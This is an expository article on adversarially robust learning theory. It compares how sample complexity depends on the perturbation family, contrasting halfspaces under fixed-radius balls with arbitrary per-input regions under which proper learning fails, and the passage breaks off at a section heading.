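# Does robust learnability depend on the perturbation sets as well as the hypothesis class? Arbitrary regions and fixed-radius balls

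## What robust learning asks for, and the two choices that define a problem

Adversarially robust learning is a branch of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can infer from a limited number of examples. It deals with classifiers, rules that assign a label to each input, when an adversary may alter an input before the classifier labels it. Two choices define a problem in this field. The hypothesis class, H, is a fixed family of classifiers whose best member the learning algorithm (the learner) must match. The perturbation family, U, specifies how the adversary may alter each input. The classical theory explains how the amount of training data needed depends on H. Researchers began asking much more recently whether it also depends on U, and on whether the permitted alterations form balls of one size or regions of any shape.

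The standard example comes from image classification. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues altered a photograph of a school bus too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network that had correctly identified the bus labelled the altered picture an ostrich. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, retells the case and traces the problem to work on spam filters from 2004. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, mentions a physical version, small stickers on traffic signs that mislead self-driving cars.

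The adversary in this theory acts only at test time. In the setup described by *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018), the learner receives clean training data and commits to a classifier. A new example then arrives with its true label, and the adversary, who knows both the input and the label, replaces the input with any point from a set of permitted replacements. The classifier has to label the replacement. Because error is measured on the worst permitted replacement, we can assume the adversary also knows the classifier. Attacks at test time are called evasion. Tampering with training data, which this adversary cannot do, is called poisoning and has its own literature.

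### Learning without an adversary

The standard of comparison is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It assumes an unknown probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label, either +1 or −1. The learner receives m independent draws from this distribution and outputs a classifier, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw. The sample complexity is the number of examples that suffices, for any distribution, to bring the error within ε of the best error in H with probability at least 1 − δ. In the realizable setting, some member of H has error zero, so the learner aims for error at most ε. The agnostic setting drops that assumption.

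The property of H that matters is how flexibly it can label points, which is measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension v. A class shatters a set of points if its members produce every possible labelling of them, and v is the size of the largest set that H shatters. For example, if H is the class of straight lines in the plane, each labelling one side +1 and the other −1, then v is 3, even though H is infinite. Three points that form a triangle have eight labellings, and lines produce all of them. A line can separate any one corner from the other two or leave all three on one side, and swapping the labels of the two sides gives the rest. Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can give it a different label from all of them. If the four form a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite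 corners from the other pair. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, also known as halfspaces, v is d + 1.

A small v limits how many different behaviours H can show on a sample. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with v = 3 produces at most 166,751 labellings of 100 points, out of roughly 10³⁰ conceivable ones. With so few behaviours to compare, a large enough sample is unlikely to make any bad classifier look good. This leads to the two ordinary rates, which hold up to constant factors:

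- realizable: (v + log(1/δ))/ε examples
- agnostic: (v + log(1/δ))/ε² examples

The sample size grows as 1/ε in the realizable setting because the learner can discard a classifier after one mistake. A classifier with error above ε makes no mistakes on m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is tiny once m is several times 1/ε. In the agnostic setting even the best classifier may err, so the learner has to estimate how often each one does, and estimating a frequency to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples. For v = 3 and ε = 0.01, the leading term is 300 in the realizable setting and 30,000 in the agnostic setting. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) notes that both rates match classical lower bounds.

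Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the obvious way to learn, chooses a member of H with the fewest errors on the training data and nearly attains these rates. In the realizable setting, its standard guarantee has an extra factor of log(1/ε), and Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, note that a single ERM classifier provably cannot reach the optimal bound. Hanneke removed the factor in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) by taking a majority vote of many classifiers, so voting helps even without an adversary, though only by a logarithmic factor. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, show that three classifiers are enough. They split the sample into three blocks, fit an error-free member of H to each block, and take the majority vote.

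### Adding the adversary

The perturbation family U assigns to every input x a perturbation set U(x), the points that the adversary may put in place of x. The robust loss of a classifier h on an example (x, y) is 1 if h gives a wrong label to any point of U(x), and 0 otherwise. The robust risk is the average of this loss over the distribution:

R(h) = probability, over a random (x, y), that h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x).

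A classifier must therefore give every point in U(x) the correct label, y. If its boundary runs through U(x), the adversary can always find a misclassified point, whatever y is. Cullina and colleagues represent this by giving each classifier a third output, besides +1 and −1, that means "always wrong" and applies to every x whose perturbation set the boundary cuts.

This definition keeps the label y fixed across U(x), which seems right for the school bus, since a slightly altered bus is still a bus. Gourdeau contrasts it with a definition that requires h to agree with the true labelling rule at every point of U(x). The two definitions give different results when the true boundary passes through U(x). The true rule then counts as wrong at x under the fixed-label definition, but it never errs under the alternative. The fixed-label definition is more common, and the definitions below assume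 it.

The learner's task is the same as in ordinary PAC learning, with robust risk in place of error. Given m clean examples, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a classifier whose robust risk is within ε of the lowest in H. "Realizable" means that some classifier in H has zero robust risk. This is a stronger condition than ordinary realizability because the classifier's decision boundary must avoid the perturbation sets of almost all inputs that occur.

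Enlarging the perturbation sets never lowers the robust risk of any classifier, so the best achievable robust risk in H stays the same or rises. Sample complexity is a different quantity, the number of examples the learner needs to get close to that best risk. It may be small even when every classifier in H has high robust risk.

The obvious method is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which chooses a member of H with the fewest robust errors on the training data. Its practical counterpart is adversarial training, in which engineers fit a neural network to the training examples and adversarially altered versions of them. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, treats such methods as heuristics for RERM, because they are not guaranteed to find the true minimum. This difficulty does not affect sample complexity, which is the number of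 examples a learner needs when its computation time is unlimited.

RERM is a proper learner, so it must output a member of H. An improper learner may output any classifier, but its benchmark is still the best member of H, so the extra freedom does not make the target harder. The typical improper output is a majority vote over members of H. Suppose three lines enclose a triangle and each labels the side containing the triangle +1. The vote labels a point +1 if at least two of the lines do. The boundary of the resulting +1 region has corners, so no single line can reproduce it.

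### From single points to arbitrary regions

At one extreme, U(x) contains only x. The adversary then cannot change the input, so robust loss equals ordinary loss and the problem is ordinary PAC learning.

Another family consists of balls of a fixed radius, where U(x) contains every point within distance r of x. For images, the distance is usually the largest change in any one pixel, so the ball contains every image that differs from the original by at most r in each pixel. Hanneke and Shaeiri give the example of medical images labelled by whether the scan shows an abnormality. Every input gets the same set, moved to a new centre.

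Arbitrary regions need not have that regularity. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, let each point x have its own region, of any shape. In the plane, one input's region may be a small disc, its neighbour's a long thin strip, and a third input's two pieces far apart. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, require only that no perturbation set be empty. This generality is useful in practice because the set of changes that a person would fail to notice in a photograph is hardly a ball in pixel space, and it presumably varies from one photograph to the next. But the definition also admits families built purely to make learning hard, with no resemblance to any real attack, and a theorem about arbitrary regions covers those as well.

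### When robust training error can be trusted

The main tool for analysing RERM is the robust loss class. For each h in H, this class contains the function that maps a labelled example (x, y) to the robust loss of h on it. On m labelled examples, each h produces a string of m zeros and ones, whose ones mark the examples where h is robustly wrong. The class shatters the examples if all 2^m strings occur. Its VC dimension, which Cullina and colleagues called the adversarial VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of labelled examples it shatters.

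Without an adversary, this number equals v, because the loss of h at (x, y) determines the label h(x) and vice versa. With an adversary, the loss is a single zero or one that summarises how h behaves on all of U(x), which may contain infinitely many points. The VC dimension of H describes how H can label points, which no longer determines how many loss patterns can occur, so the adversarial VC dimension needs a separate calculation for each pair (H, U).

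If the adversarial VC dimension of H is finite, RERM works because of uniform convergence: given enough examples, robust training error is close to robust risk for all members of H at once. If the two differ by at most ε/2 throughout H, the classifier that RERM picks has robust risk at most ε/2 above its robust training error. That training error is no higher than that of the best member of H, which is at most ε/2 above the best member's robust risk. The robust risk of RERM's classifier is therefore within ε of the best in H. According to Montasser's thesis, this takes on the order of (adversarial VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. There is some reason to doubt that such a guarantee holds for networks at realistic sample sizes, since adversarial training often yields a low robust error on the training data and a much higher one on fresh data.

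This argument fails when the adversarial VC dimension is infinite, but that does not by itself show that robust learning is impossible. In ordinary learning, an infinite VC dimension does make learning impossible. Suppose H shatters a very large set of points, and each point is labeled by a coin flip. Some member of H fits every possible labeling, so the problem is realizable. But the labels in the training sample give no information about the remaining ones, so the learner gets about half of those wrong. If v is infinite, the set can be arbitrarily large, and no amount of data helps.

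The coin-flip argument need not carry over to robust loss. Under ordinary loss, a classifier that is wrong about x becomes right when the label of x flips, which is why every outcome of the coins has a perfect classifier in H. But a classifier that is robustly wrong about x may have its boundary running through U(x), in which case it is wrong under either label. H may then contain no robust classifier for the learner to match after some flips, and the impossibility proof fails. Montasser and colleagues connect this to Vapnik's "General Learning", a framework for arbitrary loss functions in which a finite VC dimension of the loss class is sufficient but not always necessary for learning. Where uniform convergence fails, a rule other than minimizing training error may still succeed.

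### Three questions about learners, and two kinds of bound

A claim that some pair (H, U) is "not robustly learnable" can mean three different things, depending on which of these questions it answers:

- Does RERM succeed? It does if any member of H with the fewest robust training errors is good enough, however the learner breaks ties.
- Does any proper learner succeed? A more careful rule might pick well among the tied members, or prefer a member with more training errors. To rule this out, a proof has to produce a bad distribution for every rule whose output stays inside H.
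- Does any learner succeed at all? A negative answer has to defeat majority votes and every other kind of output too.

If RERM succeeds, so does some proper learner, and hence some learner. But RERM's failure does not imply that other learners fail. In ordinary PAC learning, ERM succeeds whenever any learner does, because ERM succeeds if v is finite and every learner fails if v is infinite.

Bounds on sample complexity also come in two kinds. One kind applies to a single pair of H and U, such as linear classifiers with balls of radius r, and may use any relationship between the two. The other fixes H and holds for every U. A bound of this second kind can't be lower than the ordinary rate, because it has to cover the family in which U(x) contains only x, whereas a bound for one pair can be. Hanneke and Shaeiri study the second kind. Their learner still knows U and may use it, but the number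 of examples must not depend on U. A proof that one unusual family makes a class hard to learn limits how good a bound for every U can be, but doesn't settle whether the class is hard to learn with balls.

Both kinds of bound are worst cases over data distributions, so some well-known gaps between ordinary and robust learning on particular distributions do not show that the sample complexities differ. Montasser and colleagues discuss a result of Schmidt and others on data from a mixture of two Gaussians in d dimensions, where a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy but robust accuracy takes at least about √d/log d. Linear classifiers in d dimensions need on the order of d examples in the worst case even without an adversary, so a gap of that size is compatible with no gap in sample complexity.

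## Linear classifiers under balls: no extra data needed

For linear classifiers under balls of a fixed radius, the worst-case data requirement is the same with an adversary as without one. Cullina and colleagues proved this in 2018, which settled a question that Schmidt and colleagues had raised about halfspaces. Let B be a closed, convex set in d dimensions that is symmetric about the origin, so that it contains −u whenever it contains u. Let U(x) = x + B, the copy of B centred at x. Then the robust loss class of halfspaces has VC dimension

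d + 1 − dim(V),

where V is the largest linear subspace inside B. A ball of finite radius contains no complete line, whatever the norm, so dim(V) is 0 and the adversarial VC dimension is d + 1, the same as v. By uniform convergence, RERM then learns halfspaces robustly from about (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, which is the ordinary agnostic rate. In the realizable setting the usual guarantee for ERM carries over in the same way.

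The subtracted term matters when the adversary has unlimited reach in some direction. For example, if the adversary can set one feature of the input to any value, B contains a whole axis. Any halfspace that gives this feature a non-zero weight is then robustly wrong on every example, because the adversary can always push the input across the boundary. These halfspaces all have the same losses, so together they contribute only one loss pattern to the class. The remaining halfspaces ignore the feature and are in effect halfspaces in d − 1 dimensions. The adversarial VC dimension therefore falls to d, although the best achievable robust risk may be much higher.

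### Why the dimension does not grow

A halfspace has a weight vector a and an offset b, and it labels x with the sign of a·x − b. On an example (x, y), the quantity y(a·x − b) is positive when the label is right. The adversary adds some u from B to x, which changes this quantity by y(a·u). Because B is symmetric, the largest reduction is the same for both labels. It equals the largest value of a·u over all u in B, known as the dual norm of a and written ‖a‖. If B is the Euclidean ball of radius 1, ‖a‖ is the ordinary length of a. If B is the cube that allows every coordinate to change by up to 1, ‖a‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The halfspace is robustly correct on (x, y) exactly when

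y(a·x − b) − ‖a‖ > 0.

Dividing by ‖a‖ gives a geometric reading: the signed distance from x to the boundary, in the norm whose unit ball is B, has to exceed 1. Multiplying a and b by the same positive number does not change the classifier, so we can assume that ‖a‖ = 1. The signed distance is then simply y(a·x − b), which is linear in the d + 1 numbers that make up a and b. (A classifier that gives every input the same label has a = 0, but on finitely many examples it behaves like a halfspace with a very distant boundary.)

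The rest of the proof is linear algebra. Take n labelled examples, with n at least d + 2.

1. Each halfspace produces a list z of n signed distances. Since these are linear in d + 1 parameters, all such lists lie in a subspace of at most d + 1 dimensions.
2. The halfspace is robustly correct on example i exactly when zᵢ − 1 > 0, so the signs of these differences determine its losses.
3. The subspace does not fill the n-dimensional space, so some non-zero vector w is perpendicular to every list z. Choose between w and −w so that the entries of w add up to zero or more. At least one entry is then positive.
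4. Suppose a halfspace is robustly correct wherever wᵢ is positive and robustly wrong wherever wᵢ is negative. Then the sum of wᵢ(zᵢ − 1) is positive, because no term is negative and at least one is positive. But the sum of wᵢzᵢ is zero, so the total is minus the sum of the wᵢ, which is at most zero. No halfspace can have this pattern of losses.

So halfspaces cannot shatter any d + 2 labelled examples in the robust sense, but they can shatter some set of d + 1. We can get such a set by scaling up d + 1 points that halfspaces shatter in the ordinary sense until the gaps between them are much larger than the perturbation sets.

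The points 0, 2 and 4 on a line give an example of the missing pattern when B is the interval from −1 to 1. If all three labels are +1, w is (1, −2, 1), and the missing pattern is robustly correct at 0 and 4 but wrong at 2. No single threshold produces this pattern, because a classifier with one threshold that labels both [−1, 1] and [3, 5] as +1 must also label everything between them +1. If the labels are +1, −1 and +1, w is (1, 2, 1), and no threshold is robustly correct on all three points.

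Cullina and colleagues also give a second proof, which needs only that the two sides of the boundary are convex. We can split any d + 2 points into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, so without an adversary no halfspace can label one group +1 and the other −1. With an adversary, we choose a pattern of losses under which, possibly after a shift by some u in B, every point in the first group gets the label +1 and every point in the second gets −1. A particular shift achieves this for each robustly wrong example, while any shift works for the robustly correct ones. We can therefore choose the shifts of the correct examples to offset the others, so that the hulls of the shifted points overlap again. The halfspace would then have to give some point both labels, which is impossible. Offsetting the shifts in this way depends on every example having the same set of shifts available.

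### The radius may vary, but the shape may not

The theorem assumes one radius for all inputs. Its proof needs less than that, as a short derivation shows, though the derivation is not in the paper and extends its argument. Let the ball around x have its own radius r(x), so that U(x) = x + r(x)B. The adversary can now reduce y(a·x − b) by r(x)‖a‖, and the halfspace is robustly correct when

y(a·x − b) − r(x)‖a‖ > 0.

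For a given example, r(x) is fixed, so the left side is linear in d + 2 quantities: the d entries of a, the offset b and the norm ‖a‖. The signs of functions that are linear in D parameters can shatter at most D points, so the dimension is at most d + 2.

We can lower the bound by one more, back to d + 1, because ‖a‖ is never negative. We repeat the argument above with zᵢ = yᵢ(a·xᵢ − b), this time without fixing ‖a‖, and choose the sign of w so that the sum of wᵢr(xᵢ) is at least zero. If the sum is exactly zero, we choose a sign that gives w a positive entry. With this choice of sign, the sum of wᵢ(zᵢ − r(xᵢ)‖a‖) is at most zero, so the same pattern of losses is impossible. Halfspaces therefore need no more data than in ordinary learning, even if the radius varies arbitrarily between inputs, such as 0.01 at one and 5 at its neighbour.

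The bound grows with the number of different shapes. Suppose that some inputs have Euclidean balls around them and others have cubes. The condition for robust correctness then involves two dual norms, which depend on a in different ways. With s shapes there are s such numbers, and the same argument gives a bound of d + s, because w must also be perpendicular to s − 1 lists of radii. A shape that contains the origin but is not symmetric about it counts as two, since the adversary pushes positive and negative examples in opposite directions. If every input may have its own shape, this argument no longer gives a bound, and for some families of regions, every proper learner of linear classifiers fails.

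Convexity matters much less. In *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) observe that a halfspace labels every point in a set correctly if and only if it does so for the set's convex hull. So even if a bounded, closed and symmetric B consists of several separate pieces, the theorem still applies to its hull.

### When the norm affects the amount of data

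The d + 1 bound is the same for every norm, but it applies to the worst-case data distribution. On many distributions, linear classifiers need far fewer than d examples. If the data lie well away from the boundary, ordinary learning has guarantees that depend on the size of this gap, called the margin, rather than on d. Depending on the norm, an adversary can remove this advantage.

The usual tool is Rademacher complexity. To define it, we attach a random sign, +1 or −1, to each of the m training inputs and find the function in the class whose values correlate best with the signs. The Rademacher complexity is this best correlation averaged over many draws of the signs, and it controls how far training loss can stray from true loss. The ℓₚ norm of a vector a is (|a₁|ᵖ + … + |a_d|ᵖ)^(1/p), so ℓ₁ is the sum of absolute values and ℓ₂ is Euclidean length, while ℓ∞ is the largest absolute value.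 Rademacher complexity is useful for linear functions with bounded weights. If the weights have ℓ₂ norm at most W and the inputs have Euclidean length at most 1, the ordinary Rademacher complexity is at most W/√m, however large the dimension d is.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, studied ℓ∞ attacks, in which the adversary may change every coordinate by up to r. For weights with ℓₚ norm at most W, the attack adds a term of about rW·d^(1 − 1/p)/√m to the Rademacher complexity, and they proved a lower bound that matches up to a constant. The factor d^(1 − 1/p) is √d when p = 2 and 1 when p = 1. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended this to attacks in any ℓₛ norm, where the factor is the larger of d^(1 − 1/s − 1/p) and 1.

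The dimension factor comes from the dual norm. The adversary reduces y(a·x) by r‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the dual norm of the weights. This reduction is the same at every training point, so in the Rademacher complexity it multiplies the average of m random signs, which is typically about 1/√m. When the weights have ℓₚ norm at most W, the largest possible value of ‖a‖ is W times the dimension factor. The factor is 1 when 1/s + 1/p is at least 1, which means that the constraint on the weights is at least as strict as a constraint on the dual norm. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784 and the factors are as follows.

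| Norm of the attack | Weights bounded in ℓ₁ | Weights bounded in ℓ₂ | Weights bounded in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ₂ | 1 | 1 | √d = 28 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | √d = 28 | d = 784 |

Since the term shrinks only as 1/√m, offsetting a factor of 28 takes 784 times as many examples. The shape of the perturbation set helps explain the size of the factor. A cube that allows changes of r in each coordinate has corners at Euclidean distance r√d from its centre, so an ℓ∞ attack can move an example much farther than r in Euclidean distance, which is the distance that matters for a learner that controls the Euclidean length of its weights.

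The practical advice is to match the constraint on the weights to the attack, which means constraining their ℓ₁ norm for ℓ∞ attacks. Yin and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Penalizing the ℓ₁ norm reduced the gap between robust error on training data and new data, and the gap grew with the dimension. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) uses exact formulas for high-dimensional data and reaches the compatible conclusion that, when data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the perturbations grow.

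None of this contradicts the d + 1 theorem, which concerns worst cases. Yin and colleagues point out that VC bounds usually depend on the number of parameters, whereas Rademacher bounds depend on the norms of the weights and the data and can be much tighter. The Rademacher lower bounds apply to uniform convergence, so they do not rule out a learner that succeeds without it.

In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) construct distributions on which some linear classifier has zero robust loss at radius r, but the expected robust loss of any algorithm is at least of order d/m. The standard maximum-margin algorithm reaches an ordinary error of order 1/m on the same distributions. This gap appears for attacks in every ℓₚ norm with p above 1, including ℓ₂, where the Rademacher factor for ℓ₂ weights is 1. A small tilt of the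 boundary does not harm ordinary accuracy, but a robust learner has to place the boundary very precisely, and only examples close to the margin show where it should go.

This gap closes if the classes are further apart. For data that a linear classifier separates at radius r + γ, Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose robust loss at radius r is of order Δ²/(γ²m), where Δ is the diameter of the input space. The dimension no longer appears in this bound. So "no extra data" holds for the worst distribution, but on a particular distribution where ordinary learning is easy, robust learning can need more data by a factor of order d.

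*Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) proves the first bound on the ordinary error of large-margin halfspaces that is asymptotically tight in the trade-off between the margin, the share of training points that have it, the failure probability and the number of training points m. For halfspaces, having a margin of r in the right norm is the same as being robust at radius r, so the share of training points with that margin also measures robustness on the sample. But the bound applies only to ordinary error on new data, and a corresponding guarantee for robust error would need a separate argument.

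### When the norm affects the computing time

In the realizable setting, Montasser, Goel and colleagues show that a learner can carry out RERM efficiently if it has an efficient separation oracle for the perturbation sets. Such an oracle takes two points x and z and either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a hyperplane that separates z from U(x).

Their algorithm searches the space of weight vectors. The vectors that are robustly correct on the whole sample form a convex set, because any weighted average of two of them is also robustly correct. The ellipsoid method, a classical procedure in convex optimization, can find a point in such a set if it is given a hyperplane separating each failed candidate from the set. A successful attack provides this hyperplane. If the candidate mislabels some z in U(x), then the inequality y(a·z) > 0 holds for every valid solution a but not for the candidate,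 so it defines the hyperplane. To find such a z, the algorithm runs the ellipsoid method a second time, on the part of U(x) that the candidate mislabels, and this second run requires the oracle.

Requiring a separation oracle is close to the weakest possible requirement, because Montasser and colleagues prove that anyone who can efficiently compute the robust loss of every halfspace can also build an approximate one. Such an oracle is easy to provide for balls in the ℓₚ norms, so halfspaces can be robustly learned in polynomial time under any of these norms in the realizable setting. The algorithm also handles convex sets whose shape changes from input to input, but zero robust error on the sample then need not carry over to new data. By contrast, Montasser and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, RERM is intractable for thresholds of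 quadratic polynomials under ℓ∞ attacks.

Noise makes the problem harder, but Montasser and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for every ℓₚ ball when each label flips at random with a fixed probability below one half. If the true halfspace is robust at radius r, the guarantee for the learned halfspace holds at the slightly smaller radius (1 − c)r, where c can be any positive constant.

In the agnostic setting, finding a nearly optimal halfspace is intractable in the worst case even without an adversary. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, therefore relax the goal. For example, they require the learner's robust risk at radius 0.9r to be at most 1.1 times the best robust risk at radius r, plus ε. When inputs lie in the unit ball of the attack's norm, their algorithm takes time 2^(O(1/r²))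 multiplied by a polynomial in d and 1/ε for any fixed finite p of at least 2. For ℓ∞ it takes d^(O(1/r²)) multiplied by a polynomial in 1/ε. At r = 0.1, the bound for finite p has a huge constant but grows modestly with d, while the exponent of d in the ℓ∞ bound is of order 100.

The difference comes from online learning, in which an algorithm receives examples one at a time and corrects itself after each mistake. For halfspaces with a margin, known online learners make at most M mistakes, where M is of order p/r² for finite p and log(d)/r² for ℓ∞. Diakonikolas and colleagues run an online learner on a list of examples, pick at random a training example that the resulting halfspace gets robustly wrong, add it to the list and repeat. Some picks may be noise that the best halfspace also gets wrong, which could mislead the learner. But as long as the current halfspace is clearly worse than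 the best one, each pick has a constant chance of being an example the best halfspace gets robustly right. About M such picks in a row are enough, so a run succeeds with probability around 2^(−O(M)), and the algorithm makes about 2^(O(M)) runs. For ℓ∞, substituting log(d)/r² for M gives the power of d.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that a proper learner cannot do much better for ℓ∞, assuming the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis roughly states that approximating 3SAT, a standard logic problem, very closely takes exponential time. If it holds, any proper learner that stays within a factor of 1.5 of the best risk has a running time whose exponent of d grows in proportion to 1/r². In this sense, the ℓ∞ norm is provably harder than the ℓ₂ norm. The result applies when the learner gives up only a sufficiently small fraction of the radius. The paper leaves open whether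 a faster algorithm exists for learners that settle for a tenth of the radius.

The extra difficulty is almost entirely computational. With the same slack, the algorithm needs only about p/(ε²r²) examples for finite p and log(d)/(ε²r²) for ℓ∞, where log(d) is less than 7 for 784 pixels. As in the work of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a small gap between the benchmark's radius and the guarantee's radius removes almost all dependence on the dimension.

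### Faster algorithms for well-behaved data

Work in 2025 and 2026 has avoided the worst case by making assumptions about the input distribution and letting the learner output something other than a halfspace. Even without an adversary, the fastest known agnostic algorithm for halfspaces on Gaussian data is improper. It fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies by whether the polynomial exceeds a threshold. The resulting classifier can be accurate but very fragile, because the boundary of a high-degree polynomial may wind so tightly through the space that a large share of inputs lie very close to it.

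Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, fixed this for a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian. They measure fragility by boundary volume, the probability that a random input lies within Euclidean distance r of a point with a different label. For a halfspace on such data, the boundary volume is at most of order r. Their algorithm fits the polynomial under an added constraint that random noise should rarely change the label. It then estimates how often noise changes each input's label and flips the label if this happens too often, which removes small regions with the wrong label. The resulting classifier has ordinary error within O(ε) of the best halfspace and boundary volume of order r + ε.

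Robust risk is at most the sum of ordinary error and boundary volume, so this gives a robust guarantee. But Lange and Vasilyan compare with the best ordinary error and add a term of order r, whereas in the d + 1 theorem RERM comes within ε of the best robust risk. Their method also uses far more data. Its running time and number of examples are both about d^(1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, while RERM needs on the order of d/ε² examples if computing time is no concern. They report that no known proper agnostic algorithm runs in time below exponential in d for general distributions in this family.

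*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) extended the approach from halfspaces to every classifier with a small boundary, again for Gaussian data and Euclidean balls. A boundary is small if, for every r, the probability of lying within r of it is at most Kr. K is constant for halfspaces and Euclidean balls, and of order √(log n) for an intersection of n halfspaces. The 2025 method does not extend this far. A band between two parallel hyperplanes, much narrower than r, looks like an island of wrong labels, so the correction step would erase it.

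The new algorithm gives the polynomial an extra input that represents the size of the perturbation. It requires the polynomial to change at least as fast in this input as in any direction of the original space. This constraint is easy to enforce, and it limits how much the polynomial can vary within a ball of radius r, a quantity that is NP-hard to compute directly. The output has ordinary error within ε of the best classifier in the class and boundary volume of order Kr. When Kr is at most of order ε, the running time is about d^(K²/ε²), again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This matches the known lower bound for learning the same class without a robustness requirement using statistical query algorithms, a broad family of algorithms.

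## Linear classifiers near the origin under arbitrary regions: proper learning fails

If the perturbation sets may have any shape, a proper learner of linear classifiers can fail no matter how much data it gets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved this in 2022 for W-bounded linear classifiers, the halfspaces whose boundary passes within a fixed distance W > 0 of the origin. For a halfspace that labels x with the sign of a·x − b, this means that |b| is at most W times the Euclidean length of a. They showed that there is a perturbation family U under which every proper learner fails for every number of examples m. For each learner and each m, there is a distribution on which some W-bounded classifier has zero robust risk, but the learner's output after m examples from that distribution has robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

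So if ε is 1/8 and δ is below 1/7, no number of examples is enough. This includes proper learners that make random choices.

The class alone does not explain this failure. Its VC dimension is still d + 1, because we can take d + 1 points that halfspaces shatter and shrink the set towards the origin until all the boundaries we need pass within W of the origin. With fixed-radius balls, the d + 1 bound on the adversarial VC dimension holds for every subset of the halfspaces, so RERM learns W-bounded classifiers at the ordinary rate.

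### One piece of a sphere for each subset

The construction uses a sphere around the origin whose radius R is slightly larger than W. The boundary of a W-bounded classifier passes within W of the origin, so it always leaves part of the sphere on each side. A boundary at distance exactly W cuts a small cap off the sphere. This cap shrinks to a point as R approaches W, so in two or more dimensions we can fit any number of disjoint caps on the sphere by choosing R close enough to W.

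For a fixed number of examples m, we take 3m inputs, all with label −1. We divide the sphere into pieces, one for each set T of m inputs, and make every piece large enough to contain a whole cap. The perturbation set of an input is the union of the pieces whose set T contains that input. We can place each input in its own perturbation set, so that the adversary can leave it unchanged.

For each T, let h_T be a classifier that labels a cap inside the piece for T as +1 and the rest of the sphere as −1. The adversary can move any input in T into the cap, so h_T is robustly wrong on all m of them. The perturbation sets of the other 2m inputs don't intersect this piece, so h_T is robustly correct on them.

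Every W-bounded classifier is wrong on at least m of the 3m inputs, because it labels some point of the sphere +1, that point lies in the piece for some T, and the adversary can move every input in T to that point. A proper learner therefore gets at least m inputs wrong and can choose only which ones.

The theorem requires a single perturbation family that works for every m. Since U can assign any region to any input, we can set aside a separate group of inputs for each m and give each group its own sphere. Each distribution in the proof uses inputs from only one group, so the groups do not interfere.

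### An example with six inputs and fifteen arcs

Let d = 2, W = 1 and m = 2, so the sphere is a circle and there are six inputs. Six inputs form 15 pairs, so we divide the circle into 15 arcs of 24 degrees, one for each pair. Every input belongs to five pairs, so its perturbation set consists of five arcs, which cover 120 degrees in total.

A line at distance 1 from the origin cuts off an arc whose half-angle has cosine 1/R. This arc fits inside one of the 24-degree arcs if its half-angle is at most 12 degrees, so R can be at most 1/cos 12°, or about 1.022. With R = 1.02, for example, the line cuts off an arc of about 22.7 degrees.

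The line for inputs 1 and 2 is robustly wrong on these two inputs and robustly correct on the other four, so its robust risk is the probability of drawing input 1 or 2. Suppose two of the six inputs, the hidden pair, never occur and the other four are equally likely. Here is the line's risk for three hidden pairs.

| Hidden pair | Inputs that occur | Inputs the line gets wrong | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
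| 1 and 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | none | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1, 2 | 1/2 |

The line for the hidden pair always has zero robust risk, but the learner must identify that pair from a sample that contains only other inputs. If its two examples are inputs 5 and 6, the hidden pair could be any of the six pairs from inputs 1 to 4. The lines for all six pairs have zero robust error on the sample, so RERM has no basis for choosing between them.

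Suppose the learner returns the line for inputs 1 and 2. Across the six possible hidden pairs, its risk is 0 once, 1/4 four times and 1/2 once, which averages to 1/4. By symmetry, the lines for the other five pairs have the same average, and a line that gives up input 5 or 6 has a higher average. With probability 1/4, both examples are the same input, so the learner has less information and the lowest possible average risk is 0.3.

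This particular problem becomes easy with more data, because after 20 examples the learner has seen all four inputs with probability about 99%, and once it has, it knows the hidden pair. But a learner with 20 examples can face the group built for m = 20, in which 20 of 60 inputs never occur. No finite number of examples is enough, because there is a group like this for every sample size.

### The averaging argument

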